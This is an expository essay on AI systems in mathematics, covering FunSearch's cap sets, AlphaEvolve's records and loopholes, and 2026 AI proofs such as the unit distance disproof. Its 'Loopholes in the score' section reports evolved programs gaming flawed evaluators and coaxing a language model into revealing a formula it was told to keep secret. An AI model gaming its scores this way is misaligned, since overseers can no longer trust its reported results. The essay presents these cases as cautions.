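The best lower bounds come from combining small cap sets in a cleverer way than taking every combination of their members. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) uses a simple version of this idea. In it, A₀ contains only the zero vector, and A₁ and A₂ are cap sets that do not contain zero, chosen so that the sum of a member of A₁ and a member of A₂ is never zero.

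The string 022 gives all the long vectors formed by joining a member of A₀ and two members of A₂, in that order. The strings 102 and 110 give vectors by the same rule, and all these vectors together form a cap set. If three vectors come from three different strings, their middle blocks are a member of A₂, zero and a member of A₁, which cannot add up to zero. If two vectors come from 022 and one from 102, their first blocks are two zeros and a member of A₁, which also cannot add up to zero. The other cases are similar.

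An *admissible set* is a collection of recipes with this property. In the version FunSearch searched for, every recipe has n symbols, of which w are nonzero, and no two recipes have their zeros in the same places. Any three recipes must have a position where their symbols are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and one other symbol. The collection is full-size if it has a recipe for every choice of the w nonzero positions. The three recipes above form a full-size collection for n = 3 and w = 2.

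Yves Edel introduced this framework in 2004 and used it to reach a lower bound of 2.2173. Tyrrell (2022), in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, raised the bound to 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical constraints. Tyrrell also calculated that the six-dimensional building blocks in that paper could not raise the bound past about 2.233, even if every desired admissible set existed. Tyrrell did not expect a computer search for more admissible sets to raise the bound significantly.

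The researchers wrote another greedy skeleton for FunSearch, in which the priority function ranks recipes instead of points. FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of 792 recipes with n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

### The symmetry in the program

To understand how the winning function worked, the researchers read its code and used FunSearch to make it more readable. The function gave high scores to many recipes that the skeleton then rejected, so they ran the search again with a small penalty for every rejected recipe that outscored one in the final set. The new function was longer, but its regularities were easier to see.

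With the twelve positions numbered from 0 to 11, the function went through them in order, but each of its tests compared entries four or eight places apart, wrapping round at the ends. It therefore dealt with the positions in four separate triples: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Rotating the entries within a triple, for example from 1, 0, 2 to 2, 1, 0, left the score unchanged. The researchers checked the whole admissible set and found that it had the same symmetry. The unchanged score did not guarantee this, since the skeleton might have accepted one recipe and rejected its rotation.

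They then guessed that other symmetric admissible sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to look for nothing else. A recipe and all its rotations now counted as one candidate, and each triple could follow only seven patterns. With 24 positions there are about 282 billion strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, but only 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, strings of eight patterns. This made much larger searches possible:

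- A full-size set with n = 15 and w = 10 gave a lower bound of 2.2194.
- An incomplete set of 43,596 recipes with n = 21 and w = 15 gave 2.2200.
- An incomplete set of 237,984 recipes with n = 24 and w = 17 gave 2.2202.

Each of these sets is a single finite object, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) says of the one with n = 15, but it yields a bound for arbitrarily high dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the total gain as the largest in 20 years. About four fifths of that gain came after people had rewritten the skeleton.

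### Who found the symmetry?

The supplement says only that "we" noticed these features. Davis attributes this to Ellenberg, a leading expert on cap sets and one of the paper's authors, and gives him 99.99 percent of the credit for the interaction.

Fewer than 1 percent of full-size admissible sets with n = 12 and w = 7 have this symmetry. Three of five FunSearch runs found a full-size set, and each of the three found a symmetric one, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the result to the search's preference for short programs, since a symmetric set takes less code to describe, and to the language model's tendency to write code like a person's. Whatever the cause, FunSearch's results showed people a rare and useful regularity that they had not been looking for.

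But FunSearch never used the regularity to narrow its search, and without the researchers' restriction it failed to find the full-size set with n = 15. The researchers noticed that the code implied a symmetry, confirmed it, defined it and guessed that it would hold elsewhere. They then used this definition to find symmetric admissible sets for n = 3, 6, 9 and 12 and every w from 1 to n − 1. The symmetric admissible set counts as a new concept by the usual test because it helped with cases beyond the one it came from, though all of them belong to the same problem. The frame did not change, since the researchers were still trying to raise the same bound with the same kind of object.

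The symmetry is a restriction that happens to leave good solutions in, though Davis's description might suggest that it is a fact about cap sets in general. Tyrrell had also used restrictions, which came from small examples and what the paper calls "educated guesswork". The supplement compares how far each approach got on a series of five increasingly large problems. The SAT solver reached only n = 9 on its own and n = 11 with Tyrrell's restrictions, while FunSearch reached n = 12 on its own and n = 15 with the symmetry. The comparison does not include the SAT solver with the symmetry, so it cannot separate the advantage of FunSearch from the advantage of restricting the search to symmetric solutions.

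### What the language model contributed

Davis mainly objects that the language model does not need to understand any mathematics. It receives two functions and writes a third like them, a million times, without being told what problem it is working on. Davis argues that a superhuman mathematician in its place would have no chance to use their ability.

This is slightly overstated. The starting function for cap sets has a one-line comment describing its output as the priority for adding a vector to "the cap set", which is at least a clue. The comment for admissible sets uses only "the set". But Romera-Paredes and colleagues mostly agree with Davis on the substance. They think the model uses little context and is best seen as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea.

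The FunSearch researchers tested how much each part of the system contributed by removing or replacing it. Every version had to find the full-size symmetric set with n = 15, which has 3,003 recipes.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt, not two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
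| No skeleton around a priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open-source model, in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Hand-made mutations in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With five runs per variant, the difference between two successes and one means nothing, and even zero could be bad luck. The sizes of the sets are more informative, and they fell most when the skeleton or the evolution was removed. The choice of language model mattered less, since runs with StarCoder did not find the full set but still found sets large enough to improve on Tyrrell's bound.

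The hand-made mutations made random changes to the code, such as inserting or deleting an operation. The researchers had tuned them so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but the mutations still did much worse than FunSearch. Davis obtained the exact figures for FunSearch's best run. It began 1,161 recipes short of the full set, was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and reached the full set after 1,732,100 calls. The mutations needed more than a million programs to get within 800 recipes of the full set, and after more than 50 million they had stalled at least 240 short.

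The model made the search far faster and took it further, but the search could make a good deal of progress without any neural network. All these versions had the symmetry built in, so the experiment measures what the model adds once people have supplied the most useful idea.

The two sides also disagree about the skeleton. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that it leaves FunSearch the part that is usually hardest to devise. Davis thinks that devising a good skeleton is much harder than devising a good priority function, and that this is why FunSearch does not let the model try. The symmetry episode supports Davis's view, since the biggest gain came from changing the skeleton. Humans also came up with the framework of admissible sets, and FunSearch had no way to replace it with a different method of building cap sets.

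### Readable programs

The case for FunSearch rests more on its output than on the model's understanding. The admissible set behind the bound of 2.2202 contains more than 200,000 vectors, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that searching for short programs steers FunSearch towards structured solutions, and that people can then read the structure.

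Davis accepts that an opaque system would have kept the symmetry hidden, and considers this interaction between program and mathematician the most interesting part of the project. But he objects to describing the search as favoring the shortest program that produces a given object. A program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by brute force, but it would take far too long to run to be useful. FunSearch's programs have to be short and fast, and they need a skeleton that suits the problem.

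Readability is also a matter of degree. The priority function for the bound of 2.2202 fits on half a page, but it contains terms that are hard to interpret, such as 0.95 raised to a number of "violations". The best example of a readable result outside cap sets comes from bin packing, where a program must put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible without knowing what comes next. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rules do this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to choose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving gaps too small to fill. A person can learn this strategy from a one-sentence description. On one test with 100,000 items, FunSearch used 0.03 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 percent for the standard rule.

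### The records since 2023

Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, built a similar system in which the language model marks parts of its program as adjustable. Each program therefore represents a family of programs, which an ordinary search explores without calling the model again. X-evolve matched FunSearch's cap sets in dimensions three to eight and needed up to a hundred times fewer model calls than earlier methods. It also found a larger symmetric admissible set, with n = 27 and w = 19, which slightly raised the lower bound on the capacity to 2.2203. The prompt includes a hint to consider relations between an entry, its mirror image and its neighbours. Zhai and colleagues say this hint helped greatly, and it resembles what people had read in FunSearch's programs.

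The larger advances came from new constructions. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) proved a lower bound of 2.2292 in November 2026, two months after Eric Naslund announced 2.22175.

| Year | Lower bound | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel | Admissible sets |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell | SAT solver |
| 2023 | 2.2184 | FunSearch | General admissible set |
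| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch | Symmetric admissible set |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | X-evolve | Larger symmetric admissible set |
| 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund | New construction |
| 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu | Building blocks that contain lines |

Earlier constructions required the small building blocks to be cap sets. Lu allows blocks that contain lines, and labels each block "marked" or "ordinary" so that two marked blocks and one ordinary block can never add up to zero. This forces any three vectors that add up to zero to share the same pattern of labels, and further steps force them to be identical. Lu's gain over X-evolve is about four times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell. Changing what counted as a building block was much more productive than searching for more recipes, although admissible sets might still have reached Lu's 2.2292, which is below Tyrrell's ceiling of 2.233.

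FunSearch still contributed to this result. Lu made the seven-dimensional building blocks by starting from the 512-point cap set and deleting one coordinate.

In June 2026, Hametner and Tyrrell made a different kind of advance by proving that, for any cap set, there is another in some higher dimension with a better growth factor, so joining copies of one fixed cap set can never reach the capacity. The theorem is almost useless for breaking records, because it would have improved X-evolve's bound only in the 452nd decimal place. But FunSearch could not have found it, since its evaluator counts the points in one set and the theorem is about all cap sets.

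Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, reports that 512 was still the record in eight dimensions in November 2026 and explains where the 512 points come from. Holden's "reflection lift" starts with a cap set that stays the same when the 1s and 2s in two chosen coordinates trade places. It replaces those two coordinates with four and copies the points in a fixed pattern. If the original has s points, and c of them have zeros in both chosen coordinates, the new cap set has 4(s + c) points. Hill's cap set has s = 112 and c = 16, which gives 512, and the result is FunSearch's cap set in different coordinates.

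The lift works on other cap sets too. Applying it to a 236-point cap set in seven dimensions, with c = 40, gives 1,104 points in nine dimensions. The previous record was 1,082, which FunSearch had matched but not beaten. So the 512-point set is now one result of a general method, nearly three years after FunSearch found it. Holden used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help explore the constructions, write the code and prepare the paper, and does not say whether the idea for the lift came from the model.

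## AlphaEvolve and mathematics at scale

FunSearch could rewrite one short function, and most of its gain on cap sets came after people changed the skeleton around that function. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite much more of a program, including the part that does the searching.

### What AlphaEvolve can change

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a loop similar to FunSearch's. A user supplies a working program, however crude, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluator. Language models then propose edits to those blocks. The main differences from FunSearch are how much the models can change and how much information they get about the problem.

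| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Calls to a language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results, the problem, papers and advice |
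| Scores | One | One or several |

Davis objected that FunSearch's model did not know what problem it was working on. This objection does not apply to AlphaEvolve unless the user deliberately hides the problem.

The user also decides whether the evolving program should build a mathematical object directly, as FunSearch's programs did, or be a search algorithm that looks for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that building directly works better for highly symmetric objects, which short programs can describe, and that searching works better for irregular ones.

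### 48 multiplications

The best-known result from AlphaEvolve is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two 2 × 2 matrices A and B is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The product has four entries, so the ordinary method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of them are

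ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

Adding these two products gives c₁₂, because the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. This saves no multiplications by itself, but five of Strassen's seven products are each used in two entries.

Strassen's method uses fewer multiplications than the ordinary one but more additions. This is worthwhile because the entries in the grid can themselves be matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block products with seven multiplications each. That makes 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. If larger n × n matrices are repeatedly split into blocks this way, the number of operations grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

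A method with 48 multiplications lowers the exponent to about 2.7925. Applied recursively six times to matrices with 4,096 rows, it would use about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

A method can be applied recursively only if it never swaps the order of a product, since AB and BA usually differ when A and B are matrices. Novikov and colleagues mention that 4 × 4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but nobody could apply them recursively. So the record depends on a rule that people chose, although they had a good reason for it.

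Every method that obeys this rule is a list of terms. Each term multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries, and a third set of weights determines how much of this product goes into each entry of the answer. For 4 × 4 matrices, a list of 48 terms has 2,304 weights, and they must satisfy 4,096 equations. Those equations require the terms to reproduce a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers called the matrix multiplication *tensor*, and the smallest number of terms that can do this is the tensor's *rank*.

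DeepMind had worked on this problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how AlphaTensor turned the problem into a game in which the tensor is the position, each move removes one term, and the program scores higher for finishing in fewer moves. AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so the record for ordinary numbers remained 49.

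AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that guesses the weights at random and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Over 15 mutations, it added random noise, a penalty for weights that were not close to integers or half-integers, and a step that replaced some weights at random. The evaluator rounded the weights to make sure a solution was exact. It scored the program by the fewest terms in any solution it found and by how often random starts reached that number. The evolved program found a solution with 48 terms and complex numbers as weights.

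The lines AlphaEvolve replaced in the starting program already used complex numbers, so it did not come up with that idea. It also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes. For example, multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix now takes 63 multiplications instead of 66. For two 3 × 3 matrices, it only matched the existing record of 23, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum.

The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, gave an equivalent method with only rational weights. They used the fact that

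(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

for any invertible matrices U, V and W. Someone can therefore change coordinates before multiplying and undo the change afterwards. Each choice of U, V and W gives a new list of weights with the same number of terms, and Dumas and colleagues found a choice that made every weight rational. Their version works in any arithmetic except where 1 + 1 = 0. They also note that an earlier paper had announced a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48.

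*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers a numerically more accurate version of the method. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) places the rational method in an infinite family and shows that no member can be changed by a *flip*, which replaces two terms that share a factor with two different terms. Flips are one way to look for new methods, but a search that used only flips could not reach any member of the family from another 48-term method. This is an example of Wiggins's point that a search strategy may be unable to reach something the rules allow.

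By the definitions used for the earlier cases, the 48-term method is a new result. It may also lead to a new concept. Certain changes of coordinates only shuffle its 48 terms, and mathematicians have used symmetries like these to reconstruct Strassen's method by hand. But Dumas and colleagues say the structural origins of the 48-term method's symmetries remain unclear. Nobody has yet used them to explain why 48 terms are enough.

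### 67 problems

One record is weak evidence of how well AlphaEvolve works in general. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported the failures too. The team included Adam Wagner, who had defended the knot study, and the Fields medallist Terence Tao. Most of the problems involve finding an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. The team needed at most a few hours on average to prepare each problem.

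AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. Novikov and colleagues had reported similar proportions for a first set of more than 50 problems, with about 75 percent matched and 20 percent improved. Many of the matched results are probably the best possible, so a match need not mean AlphaEvolve fell short. The table gives examples of gains and misses.

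| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes (side length) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Most points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Exponent comparing sums with differences of two sets (higher is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |
| Exponent comparing sums with differences of one set (higher is better) | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
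| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

In the last problem, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on of the sequence must never exceed 2 or fall below −2, for any d. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. Georgiev and colleagues then advised it to try sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at m and n, at least approximately. With this hint it reached 380, only a third of the optimum.

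Advice also contributed to some of the successes. Another team had guessed that a set of 112 points on the grid existed, but had failed for months to find one. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that the best sets probably had nearly fourfold symmetry, with axes slightly off centre and most points near the edge, and it found a 112-point set after a few days. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

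Some of the new records did not last long. Mathematicians raised the exponent from 1.1584 to 1.1731, using methods closer to the older human constructions. AlphaEvolve had also packed 11 and 12 hexagons into smaller outer hexagons than anyone had before, but Johann Schellhorn noticed that the packings were not quite symmetric and refined them. Unlike FunSearch's short programs, AlphaEvolve's search programs had not produced symmetry unprompted.

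The strength of the language model mattered more on some problems than on others. In one test, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record, at a cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

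### Search mode and generalizer mode

Georgiev and colleagues obtained most of these records in what they call *search mode*, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for better objects. Each program starts with the best object found so far and runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. It is then scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Programs that make big changes tend to score best early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. The final object often comes from several programs, each starting where the last one finished.

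A FunSearch program describes how to build an object, but a program from AlphaEvolve's search mode describes how to look for one, so reading it may reveal nothing about the object itself. People can still study the object, but this does not always help. AlphaEvolve improved one bound from 0.889 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, which is so irregular that it is difficult even to plot.

AlphaEvolve's answers to the *arithmetic Kakeya* problem were easier to understand. The problem is to determine how much information one combination of two random quantities can carry when certain other combinations carry little. Across hundreds of versions of the problem, AlphaEvolve's answers resembled bell curves on a grid. This suggested a general construction, and the researchers proved how the answer behaves across an infinite family of cases. That result became part of another paper by Tao.

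In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve must write one program that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator tests the program on many sizes and averages the scores. Georgiev and colleagues often showed AlphaEvolve its best solutions only for small sizes, because programs generalised better when they had less data to work from. In one test, AlphaEvolve had to find how far a stack of n blocks of width 1 can extend past the edge of a table. It found the exact answer, ½(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n), within a few iterations. The puzzle is a classic, so the model may have recognised it even though the researchers had disguised it.

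A harder test came from a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. When n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, which gives 2,112 for the original problem, where n = 2025. The prompt asked for a method that worked for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for those sizes, but its program gave inconsistent results on others. AlphaEvolve sometimes found a program that worked without identifying the principle behind it.

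A program that succeeds on every size tested may still fail on the next one, so a general construction needs a proof.

### From Kakeya sets to a paper on Nikodym sets

The most complete path from a pattern to a proof began with *Kakeya sets* over finite fields. The setting is the same as for cap sets, but with a prime p in place of 3. A line consists of the points reached by starting at one point and repeatedly adding the same nonzero step. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction. When p = 3, the plane has nine points and four directions, and the smallest Kakeya set has seven points.

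Georgiev and colleagues wanted small Kakeya sets for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode and scored each construction on many large primes. In three dimensions, one of AlphaEvolve's constructions works whenever p leaves remainder 1 after division by 4. It shows that a Kakeya set needs at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The gain was small, because an earlier construction had the same first two terms and differed at most by a multiple of p.

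The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. They checked the formula against the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The construction, the formula and the proof came from machines, though people had chosen the question and connected the systems.

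This worked less well in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which explained why the size of the set did not follow a simple polynomial, but AlphaProof could not formalise the argument. There was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes either, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. They also found that, after a change of variables, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one except inside a three-dimensional part of the space. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, although it could have been in a language model's training data.

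*Nikodym sets* led to more human mathematics. For every point x in the space, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points of some line through x. Mathematicians conjecture that such a set must contain nearly the whole space when p is large, so the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard even for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument. In three dimensions, their version leaves out about 2.44 p² log p points, more than both AlphaEvolve's construction and the previous record. It also extends to every higher dimension, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

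AlphaEvolve produced a promising example, but the mathematicians made it simple enough to generalise. They replaced much of the machine's construction, whereas people had kept the symmetry they found in FunSearch's cap sets.

A related experiment shows that a small hint can redirect the search. For planes over fields with p² elements, mathematicians already knew of a Nikodym set that left out far more points than AlphaEvolve's best attempt. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the achievable size but not the construction. It immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the leading terms of the known set's size.

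### Loopholes in the score

AlphaEvolve works best when a small improvement to a program slightly raises its score. One problem is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of the same radius can all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues scored how far each pair was from touching, because counting the pairs that touch would score a near miss no better than a pair far apart. In two hours, AlphaEvolve found seven cylinders that all touched to within a tiny numerical error, whereas an earlier team's computations had taken months.

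With eight cylinders, the error never fell below 0.003, which suggests that the arrangement is impossible but does not prove it. In general, a search can settle whether a record is beatable only by finding a construction that beats it.

The score also has to measure what people want. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve had to find a function with certain integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found highly irregular functions whose integrals the evaluator misestimated, giving them impossibly high scores. In later problems of this kind, the researchers allowed only functions made of steps of fixed width.

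AlphaEvolve found another loophole in a problem about large networks, where the team wanted the smallest possible proportion of triangles for each proportion of possible connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But parts of the curve of true minimums bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations that no network achieves. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and scored better than the true optimum. The team replaced the straight lines with ones that provably never cut below the curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the right answer.

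The mistake was easy to spot in that case because mathematicians already knew the optimum. On an open problem, a score that is slightly too high could easily look like a discovery.

The most elaborate example comes from a game in which AlphaEvolve's programs had to guess a hidden function. They could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The programs evolved questions that led the model to reveal the formula anyway, for example by repeating it while explaining whether it was periodic. After that, the best programs only got better at obtaining the formula quickly. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" prevented this, although its answers were often wrong.

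A correct evaluator can also produce misleading results. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for sets whose members have few different sums and few different products. For primes around a billion, its sets did slightly better than the expected growth rate. On closer analysis, the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would disappear as they grew, though too slowly for an experiment to show.

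### A new route or a new frame?

In a diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the question "What?" is assigned to people and "How?" to AlphaEvolve. In Wiggins's terms, people fix the rules of the space and the standard of value, and AlphaEvolve rewrites the search strategy. In the matrix problem, the tensor, the permitted terms and the aim of using fewer of them stayed the same, so evolving the search method changed how solutions were found within the existing frame.

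A reasonable objection is that AlphaEvolve did change a standard of success when it rewrote the formula that measured error inside the matrix program, adding its own penalty for awkward weights. But AlphaEvolve kept the penalty only because it helped the program do well on the evaluator, which still counted multiplications. A mathematician who solves an easier problem first, as a step towards the real one, changes standards in much the same way. Nothing in AlphaEvolve's loop allows it to change what ultimately counts as success, as Galois did.

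Adding more levels of search does not remove this limit. AlphaEvolve can already evolve parts of its own prompts, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites EvoX, a successor whose developers describe it as "meta-evolution". If a fixed evaluator still determines the final selection, each extra level only gives the system another way to meet the same criteria. Other successors mainly make the method more accessible. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In 2026, Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced that the company was offering AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers.

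AlphaEvolve came closest to changing a question when it exposed a mistake by Georgiev and colleagues. They were studying an inequality with two constants that concerns polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true for every such polynomial. They asked AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it could not rule out some of them.

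After looking at AlphaEvolve's best polynomials, the researchers realised that one of their limits was exact only for a polynomial with a single nonzero root, whose roots cannot add up to zero. They proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved. AlphaEvolve had corrected a belief about the problem, much as AlphaGo corrected beliefs about good play, but the researchers worked out why the belief was wrong and posed the new question.

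People often revise the frame while they use AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only hours, but most of their problems were already about bounding some number. When the right score is not obvious, people have to choose it, which can take much longer than setting up the search.

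## The AI proofs of 2026

AlphaEvolve could only look for things that its users knew how to score. The models behind the proofs of 2026 had to settle a statement chosen by people, usually an old conjecture, and follow the rules of logic, but they could introduce any objects, definitions and methods. Mathematicians had also expected some of these problems to need new theory. If machines have invented mathematical concepts, they probably did so in these proofs.

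The conjectures below are settled. Mathematicians have worked through some of the proofs, and computers have checked others step by step in Lean. Whether the proofs contain new ideas is a separate question, easiest to answer for those that people have analyzed in detail.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, among n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point with whole-number coordinates has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting changes of sign and order. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all of these distances equal to 1. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime, 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32, but they lie further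 away in the original grid, so the grid needs more points.

With the best choice of primes, this gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts agreed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that do. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, with comments from each of its nine authors.

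The construction treats the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and the two factors have the same length because they are mirror images. Their ratio, (3 + 4i)/5, therefore has length 1 and gives a unit step between points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/5. Erdős's method uses more primes to get more unit steps, but each new prime makes the denominators larger and the grid finer.

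The model used larger number systems, which contain i along with other algebraic numbers such as √5 and √13. In the right system, a single prime splits into many mirror-image pairs. If there are f pairs, and each offers k + 1 options, there are at least

(k + 1)^f / h

unit steps. Here h, the *class number*, measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the system. The denominators depend on the prime and on k, but not on f.

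These numbers are scattered densely over the plane, but they form a grid in 2f dimensions. The construction takes a bounded piece of that grid and projects it onto the plane. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives ever larger systems in which h is at most C^f for a fixed C, so a large enough k outweighs h. The set then has at most A^f points, and the average point has at least B^f neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Since B^f is a fixed power of A^f, the number of unit distances is at least about n^(1 + ε), with ε = log B / log A.

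In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. The best upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3.

### How new was the idea?

Most of the ingredients were old. Coding theorists had used the same families of number systems, and others had counted the numbers of length 1 in a fixed system. The new step was to let the systems grow without limit. Arul Shankar explains that Erdős fixed the number system and used more and more primes, while the model fixed the primes and varied the system.

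People had little reason to try a sequence of ever larger number systems. Sawin shows that replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed one gives essentially the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger ones would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had considered letting the size increase, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. The model's written reasoning includes the idea that enormous size might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

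Timothy Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He thinks the list for this proof would be fairly short. The first three hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to let the number systems grow while the primes stay bounded. Sawin told him that the third would have helped a great deal, though probably not enough to make the rest routine.

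*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) somewhat supports the idea that the list is short. Its multi-agent system, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, arrived at the same central construction after 15 rounds of exploration. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they at least knew that the problem was worth trying. Even so, two different models would be less likely to reach the same construction if the idea were far from the existing literature.

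The construction could become a new concept if it helps with other problems. Sawin tried it on two closely related ones and found serious obstacles in both. One is to find the smallest number of different distances among n points. In that problem, each prime improves the count by a factor only slightly above 1, which is too little to make up for the losses as the systems grow. Thomas Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the disproof has taught people something about the original problem. It shows that number theory is more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

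People supplied the question and the theorems the model relied on, and they improved the proof afterwards. The model used many primes and had to balance their number against the growth of the systems, but Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had put similar effort into looking for one a month earlier. But she adds that without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble them.

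### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

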